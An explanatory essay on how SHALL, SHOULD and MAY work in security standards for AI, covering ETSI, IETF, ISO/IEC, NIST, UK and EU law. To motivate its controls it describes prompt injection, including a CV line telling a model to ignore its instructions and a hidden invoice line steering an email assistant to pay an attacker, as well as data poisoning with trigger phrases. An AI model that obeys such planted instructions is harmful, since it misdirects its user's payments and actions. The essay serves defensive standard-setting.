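# SHALL, SHOULD and MAY in security standards for AI: when evidence supports a mandatory requirement

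## Standards, security controls and attacks on AI systems

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out provisions for others to follow. Each provision is a single numbered statement whose verb sets its level. SHALL marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY a permission. Standards are voluntary until a law or a contract adopts them. In Britain, for example, the enforceable security requirements for consumer devices in the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act built on a 2018 code of practice, according to the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*.

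ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard for securing AI systems from design to disposal. A committee writing such a standard has to decide whether each measure is a SHALL, SHOULD or MAY. Some measures come from ordinary computing and are decades old, but the committee has much less experience to draw on for those that address attacks first named only a few years ago.

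### Who writes standards, and which parts count

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries and is one of three bodies that the EU recognises as European Standards Organisations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national standards bodies, whose experts sit on technical committees. A subcommittee of their joint committee for information technology writes the ISO/IEC security standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes internet protocols, and its participants act as individuals. Many other technical documents use the IETF's definitions of SHALL, SHOULD and MAY.

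The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that drafts its own guidance and invites comments on it. Its best-known security publication, SP 800-53, is a catalogue of security measures. NIST is adapting that catalogue to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust entries for one type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's page, listed a concept paper and one annotated outline in October 2026, but no finished overlay. (The odd title follows from an executive order of September 2026, which told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence".)

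ETSI's *The Standards Ecosystem* (2023), a set of teaching slides, describes the procedure for producing formal standards as open to any individual or organisation, with results decided by consensus among the interested parties. Companies are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. But consensus doesn't show that a measure works, because a committee can agree unanimously on one that nobody has tested.

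The normative text in a standard sets the provisions, while the informative text only explains, illustrates or points to further reading. A company can claim conformance (ISO prefers the word "conformity") if it meets every applicable requirement, even if it ignores the informative text. Recommendations and permissions are also normative, but conformance does not depend on following them.

The ETSI standard, EN 304 223, separates normative references, which a user needs in order to apply the standard, from informative ones. It lists no normative references and 25 informative ones. The informative references include ETSI's own guide with implementation examples and its specification for assessing conformance, so even the document on how to check the provisions is formally optional reading. The numbered provisions separate requirements from explanation less clearly. Provision 5.1.3-4, on monitoring,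 is normative text but ends with an explanatory remark that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls that people apply.

### Controls, risks and outcomes

A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to reduce a security risk, such as a password rule, a locked server room or a training course. NIST's glossary entry *security control* describes controls as safeguards or countermeasures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. This means they keep confidential information secret, data and programs unaltered, and the system running.

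The words "meant to" matter in that definition because a control may not work. ISO (2018), in its vocabulary for information security management, defined a control as a "measure that is modifying risk", which on a strict reading would exclude any measure that fails. But ISO added in a note that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. That edition is no longer current, and IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27000* (2026), a commentary on the series, reports that a new one has dropped most of the glossary. However, ERA's *Control*, a glossary page of the EU's railway agency, shows that ISO's guidelines on risk management include the same caveat. A measure can therefore qualify as a control without having any effect, so calling it a control is not evidence that it works.

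A risk is something that could go wrong, and a control is a measure against it. When a company downloads a program, one risk is that someone has altered the file on the way. One control is for the publisher to post a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file and that comes out differently if even one bit has changed. The company recalculates the hash from its own copy, and a mismatch shows that the file was altered.

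A control also differs from its intended outcome, which ISO's vocabulary calls a "control objective". For example, staff training is a control, and its intended outcome is that employees recognise an attack and react sensibly. A company can train every employee and keep the attendance lists, yet see no change in how they respond to a suspicious message. Standards mix controls and outcomes. ETSI's provision 5.1.1-1 specifies a control, AI security content in the training programme, whereas provision 5.1.2-2 specifies an outcome, that AI systems withstand adversarial attacks, and leaves the means open.

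### Four attacks on AI systems

This section covers attacks on AI systems. The UK government used the same scope when it consulted on the code of practice it planned to take to ETSI. It excluded wider questions of AI safety and security risks that stem from AI, such as its use by hackers.

Understanding two of the four attacks requires some idea of what a model is. A machine-learning model is, in practice, a very large collection of numbers stored in files. These numbers, called model weights, determine how the model responds to any input. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the training data. Large language models, which produce text, have billions of weights.

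Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input, or prompt, that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the applicant has influenced the recruiter's system without having access to it. David C dates the term to 2022.

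In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants data in a training set before the model is finished to change how it behaves, for instance by putting up web pages that a developer will later collect. ETSI notes in its provision on public training data that poisoning will probably be discovered only after training, if at all.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, remove restrictions the developer built in, and rehearse attacks on it in private. Some attackers don't need the weights, because they can send the model a very large number of questions and work backwards from the answers. ETSI's standard therefore gives rate limits on access as an example of a suitable control.

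The last attack is tampering with model files. Developers often publish their weights for others to download, and an attacker may be able to replace a file in transit with a model that behaves differently. Some file formats can also carry code that runs when the user opens the file. Tampering and poisoning may have the same effect, but they call for different controls. Checking a file's hash can reveal tampering but not poisoning, because a poisoned model arrives in exactly the file that its developer released.

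### Why these attacks differ from ordinary software flaws

Much of AI security is ordinary computer security. NIST's concept paper of August 2025, quoted by MeriTalk, describes modern AI systems as "predominantly software" and links their security closely to that of the computers they run on. For example, an attacker can steal model weights from a badly protected server with methods that would also work on a customer database. The paper adds that AI systems bring challenges that traditional software does not. Two properties of models account for most of the difference.

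One weakness of language models is that they have no firm boundary between instructions and data. David C explains this by comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a fragment of a database command into a web form and a carelessly written website passes it to the database to execute. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, in a parameterised query, so that the database can never treat the text as a command. They can't make the same separation in a language model, which receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. That sequence contains both the developer's instructions and any outside text, such as a stranger's CV.

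Developers can mark the untrusted part of a prompt, or train the model to prioritise the real instructions. David C objects that these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't inherently have one, so prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never have a complete fix. He compares it to a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with low privileges tricks a program with high privileges into acting for them. He is arguing from how language models work, and only against the hope of complete prevention. Only testing can show how much a given defence lowers the odds of a successful attack.

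The other property is that nobody can determine a model's behaviour by reading its code. If a conventional program sends money to the wrong account, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and issue a patch. A language model's code is mostly generic arithmetic and is the same whether the model is sound or poisoned, because the difference is entirely in the weights. Researchers can trace some behaviours to particular parts of a model, but they cannot inspect its billions of weights and certify what it will do with every possible email.

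Testing is the remaining check, so ETSI requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, and recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model. Tests can still miss a poisoned model, which can behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. A tester who does not know the phrase is unlikely to find it by chance.

### An email assistant and six candidate controls

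These problems become more serious when a model can act. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes AI agent systems as able to make decisions and act on their own, with limited human supervision, to reach complex goals. In short, an AI agent is a model connected to tools. NIST's own examples are modest. ExecutiveGov mentions one, an office "copilot" that creates calendar entries.

A company might download a language model that its developer trained largely on public web pages, then connect it to the office mail system and the bank. The assistant would read all incoming email, including mail from strangers, and could send messages in the company's name and make payments.

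Suppose an outsider sends an invoice with a line of white text on a white background. In it, the outsider writes that the supplier has changed banks and that the assistant should pay the attached bill into a new account at once. An employee glancing at the invoice sees nothing unusual, but the mail software puts the whole message, including the hidden line, into the model's prompt. If the model treats the line as an instruction, it issues a payment order, and the bank receives a correctly formed request from a program authorized to make it. The attacker has not stolen a password or exploited a bug in the usual sense. On David C's account, the company should assume that such an attack could do as much harm as the attacker could with direct access to the assistant's tools.

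David C passes on a simple remedy from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger cannot order payments from the company's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to either. The rule is attractive, but it would prevent an assistant from paying invoices on its own, because invoices come from outsiders.

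A drafter who wants to make such an assistant safer might consider these six controls.

| Candidate control | What it involves here | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Published hashes for model files | The developer posts a hash for each file, and the company checks its download against it | Someone has altered or replaced the model |
| Minimal permissions | The company gives the assistant only the access its work needs, such as payments to known suppliers up to a fixed sum | An attacker who steers the assistant can do anything the company can |
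| Prompt-injection filter | Software examines incoming mail and holds back messages that seem to contain instructions for the model | An outsider's text takes over the assistant |
| Human approval before consequential actions | An employee confirms a payment or a sensitive message before it goes out | The assistant acts on a forged instruction, or on its own mistake |
| Records of training-data sources | The developer notes where and when it obtained its training data | Poisoned data comes to light and nobody can tell which models learned from it |
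| AI security training for staff | Employees learn how attacks on the assistant work and what to do about them | People set up or use the assistant unaware of the danger |

The ETSI standard has a counterpart for each of the six, though some match only loosely. It mentions hashes explicitly but covers filters under the more general "checks and sanitisation" for data and inputs. Its provisions on human oversight do not require a person to approve individual actions.

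Responsibility for the controls is also split between the developer and the company. Only the developer can publish the hashes or keep the records of training data, while the company decides what the assistant may access and who approves its payments. None of the six controls deals directly with the theft of weights. In this example, that risk falls mainly on the developer, and it matters little if the developer already lets anyone download the weights.

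The six controls also differ in the kind of benefit they are meant to provide. A filter is meant to stop an attack, while minimal permissions limit the damage when one succeeds. Records of data sources make it possible to find out afterwards which models a poisoned source has reached, but they prevent nothing by themselves. Each control costs money or causes inconvenience, and a company that wants to claim conformance must adopt every control the standard makes mandatory. The writers of a standard therefore have to decide which of the six should be SHALL, which SHOULD and which MAY, and what evidence would justify each choice.

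## What SHALL, SHOULD and MAY mean

The IETF, ISO/IEC and ETSI each define these words for their own documents. Their definitions of SHALL are nearly the same, but those of SHOULD and MAY differ. A SHOULD in an internet protocol imposes a duty that a "should" in EN 304 223 does not.

### The IETF's definitions

*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), the IETF document that engineers usually call RFC 2119, defines MUST, SHALL and REQUIRED as synonyms. Each marks an "absolute requirement of the specification". MUST NOT and SHALL NOT mark an absolute prohibition.

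SHOULD and RECOMMENDED mean that a reader may have a good reason to disregard the item in a given situation. Bradner added that readers must understand the full implications and weigh them carefully before choosing a different course.

MAY and OPTIONAL mark an item as "truly optional". One vendor might include it because customers want it, while another leaves it out. But even MAY creates an obligation, because software with the option and software without it have to work together, though perhaps with fewer functions.

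Bradner wrote in RFC 2119 that these words "are often capitalized", which left readers unsure what a lower-case "must" meant. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017), published as RFC 8174, clarified that the words have their special meanings only in capitals and are otherwise ordinary English. The two RFCs together make up Best Current Practice 14 (BCP 14).

Leiba also pointed out that a sentence can be normative without any of the key words. The IESG (2025), the steering group that approves IETF documents, gives the example "The client sends a CR and LF after a command" (CR and LF are the two characters that end a line). A client that sends something else departs from the protocol, although the sentence contains no MUST. Anyone who searches a specification only for capitalized key words will therefore miss some requirements.

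### How ISO/IEC and ETSI differ

ISO/IEC (2021) define the words in Part 2 of their Directives, the rulebook for drafting their standards. The 2021 edition still appears to be current, since slides by the Japanese standards bodies JISC/JSA (2026) quote a clause from the 2026 edition of Part 1 that cites "Part 2:2021". ETSI (2026) has its own drafting rules, and every ETSI standard includes a notice, *Modal verbs terminology*, that refers readers to them. The ETSI column below therefore applies to EN 304 223.

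| Word | IETF | ISO/IEC | ETSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| shall | Absolute requirement | Objectively verifiable criteria that a user has to meet, without deviation, to claim conformance | Requirement that a user has to follow strictly, without deviation, to conform |
| must | Same as SHALL | A constraint from outside the document, such as a law of nature | Barred, except in direct citation |
| should | Follow it unless there is a valid reason not to, after weighing the implications | A suggested choice that the drafters consider particularly suitable | A preferred course of action that is not necessarily required |
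| may | Truly optional, but systems with and without the option have to work together | Consent or liberty to do something | Something the document permits |
| can | No special meaning | Possibility or capability | Possibility or capability |
| will | No special meaning | No special meaning | Expected behaviour of equipment outside the document's scope |

ISO/IEC bans "must" for requirements because readers could confuse a document's requirements with facts about the world. Its example is that buildings in Japan must resist earthquakes because the country is seismically active, which is true whether or not a standard mentions it. The engineering body IEEE also deprecates "must" for requirements, according to a copy of its *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*. The IETF allows "must", so a drafter who copies a MUST from an internet specification into an ETSI document has to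 change it to "shall".

The distinction between "may" and "can" matters more in security than in most fields. "An attacker may send the assistant hidden instructions" is normal English, but under the ISO/IEC and ETSI rules it means the attacker is permitted to do so. The correct verb is "can". "May not" is worse because it could mean that something is forbidden or unnecessary. ETSI uses "need not" for the second meaning, while ISO/IEC advise against negative permissions.

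The difference matters in practice for "should", because only the IETF's definition includes a duty to weigh the implications before departing from a provision. A company could skip every recommendation in EN 304 223 without considering any of them and still conform. To make companies consider them first, ETSI's committee would have to add that duty to the standard as a separate requirement.

The type of document matters too. ETSI allows requirements only in normative documents such as European Standards, and tells drafters to avoid "shall" and "must" in reports and guides. ETSI's guide to implementing EN 304 223 is a Technical Report, so it can't add requirements to the standard, whatever its wording. Bradner similarly wrote that the force of a key word in an RFC depends on the document's status.

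### Bradner's test for an imperative

Bradner told authors to use imperatives sparingly, and only to make systems work together or to limit behaviour that could cause harm. He gives the example of limiting retransmissions, since a computer that resends lost messages too often can clog a network for everyone else.

He added that authors must not use imperatives to impose a particular method when interoperation doesn't depend on it. OASIS, another standards body, illustrates this with OpenDocument, a file format for office software. The specification fixes how programs interpret the markup and write it back out, but lets developers hold the document in memory however they like. Similarly, ISO/IEC prefer drafters to specify performance where possible, such as how strong and stable a table has to be rather than that it has four wooden legs.

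Interoperation comes first in the test because of how the IETF works. Masinter (2011) advised reading RFC 2119 alongside the IETF's rule that a specification advances only if several independent implementations of every feature work together. Security standards rarely have such a check. For example, nobody tests whether two companies' training programmes are compatible. Most of the six candidate controls for the email assistant would therefore have to qualify under the harm part of the test. Published hashes could qualify under both parts, since the developer and the company have to use the same algorithm for their results to match.

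An assistant that obeys strangers and can make payments plainly has the potential to cause harm, so it easily meets half of the harm test. But Bradner allowed an imperative only where it is "actually required" to limit the behaviour, and a control that has no effect doesn't limit it. He didn't specify how sure a drafter must be that the control works, so the test gives a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't set a standard of proof.

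The IETF now applies the test less strictly. The IESG accepts key words for some other purposes, including operational requirements such as mandatory logging, which are closer to what a security standard contains. It also noted that use of the words had become "less crisp".

### Why SHOULD is the hardest level

A SHALL is required for conformance, and a MAY is optional. Under the IETF's definition, whether someone is justified in ignoring a SHOULD depends on their reasons and how carefully they weighed them, neither of which an outsider can usually see.

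The IESG advises authors who recommend something to explain what happens to those who don't do it and why that is worse, so that readers can decide. Bradner had already asked for this in 1997, specifically for security. He warned that the effects of not following a provision "may be very subtle", and that most implementers would not have had the benefit of the discussions behind it.

The IESG also objects to using SHOULD only to avoid committing to a MUST, or to express a mere preference. A committee that can't agree on SHALL will be tempted to settle for SHOULD. Doubt about whether a control works is a better reason for choosing SHOULD than reluctance to offend a member, but readers can't tell which reason applied unless the committee explains its choice.

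The IESG accepts SHOULD for backward compatibility, when systems already in operation can't all change at once. It asks authors to state that reason and, preferably, to add that no other reason justifies departing from the provision. Authors can instead require the new method in all new implementations and recommend that these also accept the old method for a time.

IETF participants discussed the subject again on their mailing list in August 2025, after one of them questioned the use of MUST in documents for network operators, who sometimes have good reasons to break a rule. Huitema (2025), in *Re: Question about BCP 14 / RFC 8174*, argued that SHOULD effectively means "MUST UNLESS". A reader has to follow the instruction unless there is a very good reason not to, but authors generally don't state the reason.

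Huitema distinguishes MUST from SHOULD mainly by who has to change when two systems fail to work together. If one system ignores a MUST, it has violated the protocol, the other may close the connection, and the first system's developer has to fix the problem. If it ignores only a SHOULD, the other system is wrong to refuse the connection, and that system's developer has to make the change. A SHOULD is therefore close to a MUST for the person building a system, but close to a MAY for anyone dealing with the result. An auditor is in a similar position to the second system, and can't fail a company for departing from a recommendation without a further rule about the reasons for departing.

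Huitema warned that a MUST that ignores legitimate exceptions will cause failures later, while too many permitted exceptions let implementations drift away from the standard. He wrote that authors should list the exceptions if they know them, as in "MUST ... UNLESS" or "SHOULD but MAY". If they don't, they should use SHOULD and explain what to do when the other party doesn't follow the recommendation.

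Nobody in this exchange wanted a rigid formula. Huitema was answering Carsten Bormann, who had asked a language model to search an RFC for recommendations with no stated exception. The model found some, but the paragraph around one of them already explained the consequences, so Bormann doubted that the IETF should prescribe specific phrasing. Carpenter (2025), in the same thread, thought BCP 14 was "as clear as it reasonably can be" and left it to reviewers to catch unexplained SHOULDs and excessive MUSTs.

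A month earlier, Thomson (2025), in *Simplified Language for Specifying Interoperability*, had made the much more radical proposal to keep MUST and drop the other key words. He argued that SHALL and REQUIRED are redundant because they mean the same as MUST. In 644 recent RFCs that cite BCP 14, he counted 17,327 uses of MUST and 810 of SHALL. MAY is also redundant, in his view, because "a 'MAY' for one is a 'MUST' for others". If a field in a message is optional, every recipient has to handle messages with and without it, and the specification can state that requirement directly. Thomson's abstract says that any key words that aren't redundant hide interoperability problems, a criticism that most obviously applies to SHOULD.

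Thomson published this as an individual draft, which expired in January 2026 without IETF endorsement. His argument is strongest for protocols, where every connection has another party. A company training its staff has no other party, so a MAY in a security standard can't always be rewritten as a MUST for someone else. Without SHOULD, a committee with weak evidence for a control would also have to either require it or leave it out.

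### Three awkward wordings

The verb alone doesn't always determine how binding a provision is. A standard might state that a company "shall, where appropriate, obtain human approval before the assistant makes a payment". The company decides what is appropriate, so it can decide that approval never is and still claim to conform. This provision is weaker than an IETF SHOULD, because the company doesn't have to weigh the consequences of going without approval. It is also hard to reconcile with ISO/IEC's demand for objectively verifiable criteria. "Shall obtain human approval before any payment to a new supplier" is a real requirement with a condition, since two people looking at the same payment would normally agree on whether the supplier was new.

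"The company shall have a policy on the assistant's permissions" has a different weakness. It is firm and easy to check, but it requires only that a policy exist. A one-page document giving the assistant access to everything would meet it. The requirement may still be useful, because someone at the company has to make a decision and sign it. But an assessor who finds the policy still doesn't know what the assistant can do. "The company shall limit the assistant to payments to known suppliers" also uses "shall", but it restricts the permissions themselves.

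The last of the three is a recommendation with no stated exception, such as "The company SHOULD filter incoming mail for prompt injection". Under the IETF's definition, a reader has to weigh the implications of not filtering, but the sentence doesn't state them. The drafter could add that, without a filter, hidden text in any stranger's email reaches the model, and that a company whose assistant only sorts mail into folders has less to lose. The recommendation would still be a SHOULD, but a reader could make an informed choice. Under ETSI's definition, the sentence is acceptable without this explanation, and a company can disregard the recommendation.

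### Human approval in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (2025), a specification for connecting language models to tools such as databases, uses the IETF's key words and contains an unexplained SHOULD. Under the November 2025 version, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call, because the model can find and call tools by itself. A 2026 draft uses the same wording for requests in which a server asks the user's model to generate text. The protocol does not mandate any particular way of involving the user.

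"Always" makes the sentence sound stricter than it is, because a SHOULD allows exceptions. In a marketing blog, Zeo praised the designers because they had "mandated human oversight as a core requirement", but the sentence it quoted from the specification as evidence uses SHOULD.

Critics think the provision ought to be a MUST. Simon Willison, who has written about prompt injection since 2022, advised developers in April 2025 to treat it as one. The potential for harm is clear enough to satisfy that part of Bradner's test, since an attacker who takes over the model can use any tool it has. The maintainers do sometimes raise a level. They changed a SHOULD to a MUST in the section on the operation phase of a connection, according to the June 2025 changelog. But the July 2026 version still only recommends that people be able to deny tool calls, according to *The Human Gate* (Wang, 2026), a post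 for TrueFoundry, which sells an approval feature.

Ou (2026), in *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight*, cautions that people who have to approve every call grow tired of it, and he regards this as a security vulnerability, not just an annoyance. He cites an industry guide that lists flooding human reviewers with alerts as a form of attack. He would rather match the approval to the risk of each action, but the protocol has no built-in way to do so.

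Ou objects to approval of every call, but the SHOULD is about the ability to deny one. The maintainers could require client software to offer that ability and let users choose which calls need their approval. This would answer much of the criticism from both sides, although it would not protect a user who switched all approvals off. An unattended overnight job would also need an explicit exception.

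Enforcement would still be a problem. A server has no standard way to tell whether a person approved a call, so it could not refuse the connection as Huitema describes. Someone would have to inspect the client software to check compliance. Evidence is also needed to establish whether people notice the dangerous calls among the harmless ones, and changing the verb would not affect whether they do.

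### Levels set without these verbs

The controls in NIST's catalogue SP 800-53 don't use SHALL, SHOULD or MAY. They are largely written as commands, such as "Employ the principle of least privilege", which is the minimal-permissions control for the email assistant. ISO/IEC and ETSI use commands mainly for the steps of a procedure or test method. A command in SP 800-53 describes what the control involves but doesn't make the control mandatory.

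A control becomes mandatory when someone selects it, usually by adopting a baseline, which is a ready-made set of controls. A companion document, SP 800-53B, provides security baselines for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. Organisations then tailor the set to their circumstances. The same sentence can therefore be mandatory for a payment system and irrelevant to a website that only displays a canteen menu.

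Many of the commands also contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. Control RA-05, for example, requires an organisation to scan for vulnerabilities but lets it choose how often. These blanks allow very different organisations to use the same catalogue, but two organisations can then implement the same mandatory control with very different rigour unless someone else fills in the blanks.

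The AI overlays follow this form. (NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October 2026.) In an annotated outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumed that users had already implemented the moderate baseline, and asked for comments on that assumption. Each entry shows whether a control is in the baseline and how to adapt it to AI. Of the eleven controls worked out in the outline, five are in the baseline, including least privilege. The other six, such as threat modelling by developers, are additions.

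For RA-05, NIST proposed filling the blank with three occasions for a scan: when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation defines from its risk assessment. The organisation must therefore still fill in part of the blank itself. The other ten entries add only discussion, and none of the eleven changes the command itself. NIST also left organisations to apply the overlay's controls as needed, so a control is not mandatory just because it appears in an overlay.

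SP 800-218A, NIST's 2024 guidance on developing generative AI models securely, instead labels each AI-specific item as a recommendation (which an organisation should carry out), a consideration (which it should think about carrying out) or a note (which adds information). It has no label for a requirement. Separating recommendations from considerations helps a drafter who finds SHOULD too broad, but a consideration is very hard to check. A developer can satisfy it by thinking about the measure and rejecting it, and unless somebody wrote down the reasons, an assessor could not distinguish that developer from one who never read the document.

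## What a SHALL binds in practice, and whom

On its own, a SHALL in a standard binds only companies that claim to conform, and they can escape it by dropping the claim. It binds a supplier more firmly once they have promised a customer to follow the standard or applied for a certificate that depends on it. A supplier that then breaks the requirement can lose the contract or certificate, or have to pay damages. If a legislature adopts the SHALL, it binds every company within the scope of the law, including those that have never read the standard, and a regulator can enforce it.

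People call a provision "mandatory" in all three situations. The same provision can move from one situation to the next, and the committee that chose its verb has little control over whether it does.

### From standard to contract

NIST's catalogue SP 800-53 has become a contract term for US government contractors. They have to implement it under federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The firm's lawyers think SP 800-239, NIST's draft on the security of AI data centres, may also become a contract term, although NIST presents it as voluntary for private companies.

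Requirements also spread from customer to supplier. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which the government took to ETSI as the basis for EN 304 223, is voluntary. Under the code, an organisation that works with an external provider "shall" carry out a due diligence assessment and "should" ensure that the provider follows the code too. A small software firm may therefore first meet the code as an appendix to a customer's contract, and it has to accept that appendix to make the sale.

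Contracts can also change how binding a provision is. A clause requiring "conformance with EN 304 223" leaves every recommendation optional, so a buyer who wants a recommended control has to name it in the contract. A clause requiring compliance with "all provisions" turns each SHOULD into a duty, including any that the committee left as a SHOULD because it doubted the control.

### How three guidelines for consumer devices became law

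British rules for internet-connected consumer products, such as baby monitors and smart speakers, began as a voluntary code and later became law. In October 2018 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published its *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security*, with 13 guidelines. The legal blog Inside Global Tech noted that the final version replaced the draft's "must" with "shall" or "should", which it called a lesser form. Under the IETF's definitions, only the change to "should" would have weakened a requirement.

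In February 2019, ETSI issued a technical specification based on the code. ETSI (2020) expanded that specification into a European Standard, EN 303 645. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and ministers set the detailed requirements in *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), which took effect on 29 April 2024. These regulations cover only three of the code's 13 guidelines. Manufacturers have to avoid universal default passwords, publish a way to report security flaws, and publish the minimum period for which a product will receive security updates.

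The password rule kept its substance at each stage, but the consequences of ignoring it changed.

| Document | Wording of the password rule | Consequence for a manufacturer that ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice, 2018 | Passwords "shall be unique and not resettable to any universal factory default value" | None in law |
| EN 303 645, 2020 | Passwords "shall be unique per device or defined by the user" once the device has left its factory state | It could not claim conformance |
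| Regulations, in force 2024 | Passwords "must be" unique per product or defined by the user | Enforcement action, including fines |

The regulations also made some of the explanatory text binding. ETSI's standard mentions sequences such as "password1" and "password2" in a counter-example, outside the numbered provision, and the regulations prohibit passwords based on such counters. But they treat a manufacturer as compliant if it meets the corresponding provisions of EN 303 645, so following the standard's SHALL became one way to obey the law.

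The government explained its choice of those three in DCMS's *Consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals regarding consumer Internet of Things (IoT)* (2019). Making the whole code mandatory would have heavily burdened manufacturers, especially small ones, and might have dampened innovation. DCMS wanted a smaller set that it could introduce sooner. The three were also easier to test, since products "either meet these requirements or they do not". DCMS expected them to protect consumers from many of the most significant risks, such as the Mirai attack of 2016, in which malware took over large numbers of badly protected devices and used them to overwhelm websites.

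The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also made a technical argument, reported in DCMS's impact assessment, *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021). The NCSC judged that the three guidelines would make the most fundamental difference, suited every device in scope and were proportionate to the threat. It argued that the other guidelines would make "minimal difference" if nobody could easily report a flaw and users didn't know whether their device still received updates.

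This is expert judgement about which measures the others depend on, and nobody had measured the effect of the three together. DCMS did have evidence that manufacturers were not adopting them. The consumer group Which? had examined 253 products and found default passwords in 9.9% of them and clear information about the update period for only four. Only three manufacturers had publicly pledged to follow the code. DCMS estimated the net benefit of legislation at £6.8 billion over ten years, with a range of £379 million to £16.4 billion, but it reached the central figure by assuming that the new baseline would halve cyber crime incidents.

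The three requirements are also modest. ITU's slides *PSTI (Product Security) regime* classify only the password rule as a technical requirement for the product and the other two as organisational actions. The regulations don't set a minimum length for the update period, so a manufacturer can comply by announcing a very short one.

Several respondents to the consultation wanted all 13 guidelines in the baseline, or at least more than three. One feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies would follow only the three the law required. In DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things (IoT)* (2020), the government kept to three "in the first instance" and said it intended to add more in stages.

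### Could the AI code follow?

The trade association techUK, which represents more than 1,000 technology companies, responded to the government's consultation on its AI code in *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024). It pointed out that an earlier voluntary code had led to the 2022 Act because too few companies followed it. It asked the government to explain how it would measure uptake of the AI code, judge its effectiveness and decide whether to regulate. techUK estimated that the earlier move from voluntary code to regulation took about eight years, though it took five and a half counting from the final code of October 2018.

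techUK also reported an objection to the verb itself. Some of its members argued that a code of practice should contain only principles or recommendations, and that one with requirements is really a standard, written without the procedures that standards bodies have to follow. DSIT kept "shall" and defined it as "a requirement for the voluntary Code". That doesn't answer techUK's worry about what happens if a later government removes the word "voluntary".

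Some respondents wanted exactly that, according to *UK Government publishes cyber codes of practice as part of continuing efforts* (Allnutt, 2025). The government chose to take the AI code to ETSI instead. For a separate code on how company boards govern cyber risk, it said it might turn to legislation or public procurement if uptake was low. techUK's concern therefore had a precedent, but the government had not announced a plan to legislate. If ministers applied the same reasoning to AI, they would probably find it easier to adopt a provision like the one on publishing hashes than the one requiring AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, because an inspector can see whether a hash exists.

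### The European route

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before the standards supporting it were finished. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail, but requires measures against them only "where appropriate". A company can't tell from the article alone how much protection is enough.

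Harmonised standards are meant to fill that gap. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them and then publishes a reference to each accepted standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. A company that follows such a standard gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities start by assuming that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may use another method, but then it must show that the method satisfies the law. A SHALL in a harmonised standard is therefore formally voluntary, though many companies will find that following it costs less than proving that another method complies.

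The draft standard for cybersecurity under Article 15 is prEN 18282, from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The prefix "pr" marks a draft European Standard, and a draft gives no presumption of conformity. The title "European Standard" does not give one by itself either. A company can conform to every requirement in EN 304 223 and still have to demonstrate separately that it complies with Article 15.

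As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to those that are part of products such as machinery from August 2027. The standards were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the obligations to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company should therefore take its deadline from the amended text of the Act.

The AI Act's scope is narrower than its name suggests. David C's recruiter, who uses a model to score job applications, would normally be running a high-risk system because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The list doesn't include an assistant that sorts mail and pays invoices.

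### When a SHOULD becomes the measure of reasonable care

A recommendation can acquire legal force without a change in wording. In a negligence case, a court asks what a reasonably careful person would have done, and published advice is convenient evidence of that. In *Froom v Butcher* (1975), the English Court of Appeal reduced an injured driver's damages because he had not worn a seat belt. The law did not yet require drivers to wear one, but the Highway Code advised it.

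A US case about a forged payment is closer to the email assistant example. In 2010 an attacker used malware to obtain the login details of Choice Escrow, a company in Missouri, and sent $440,000 from its account at BancorpSouth to Cyprus. The bank had offered an optional procedure called dual control, in which a second employee has to approve each transfer, but Choice Escrow had declined it. Under the law, who bore the loss depended on whether the bank's security was "commercially reasonable". A federal appeals court assessed the bank's procedures against guidance from US banking regulators, which said that banks "should" use multifactor authentication, layered security or other suitable controls where a password alone was inadequate. In 2014 the court ruled for the bank, and Choice Escrow bore the loss.

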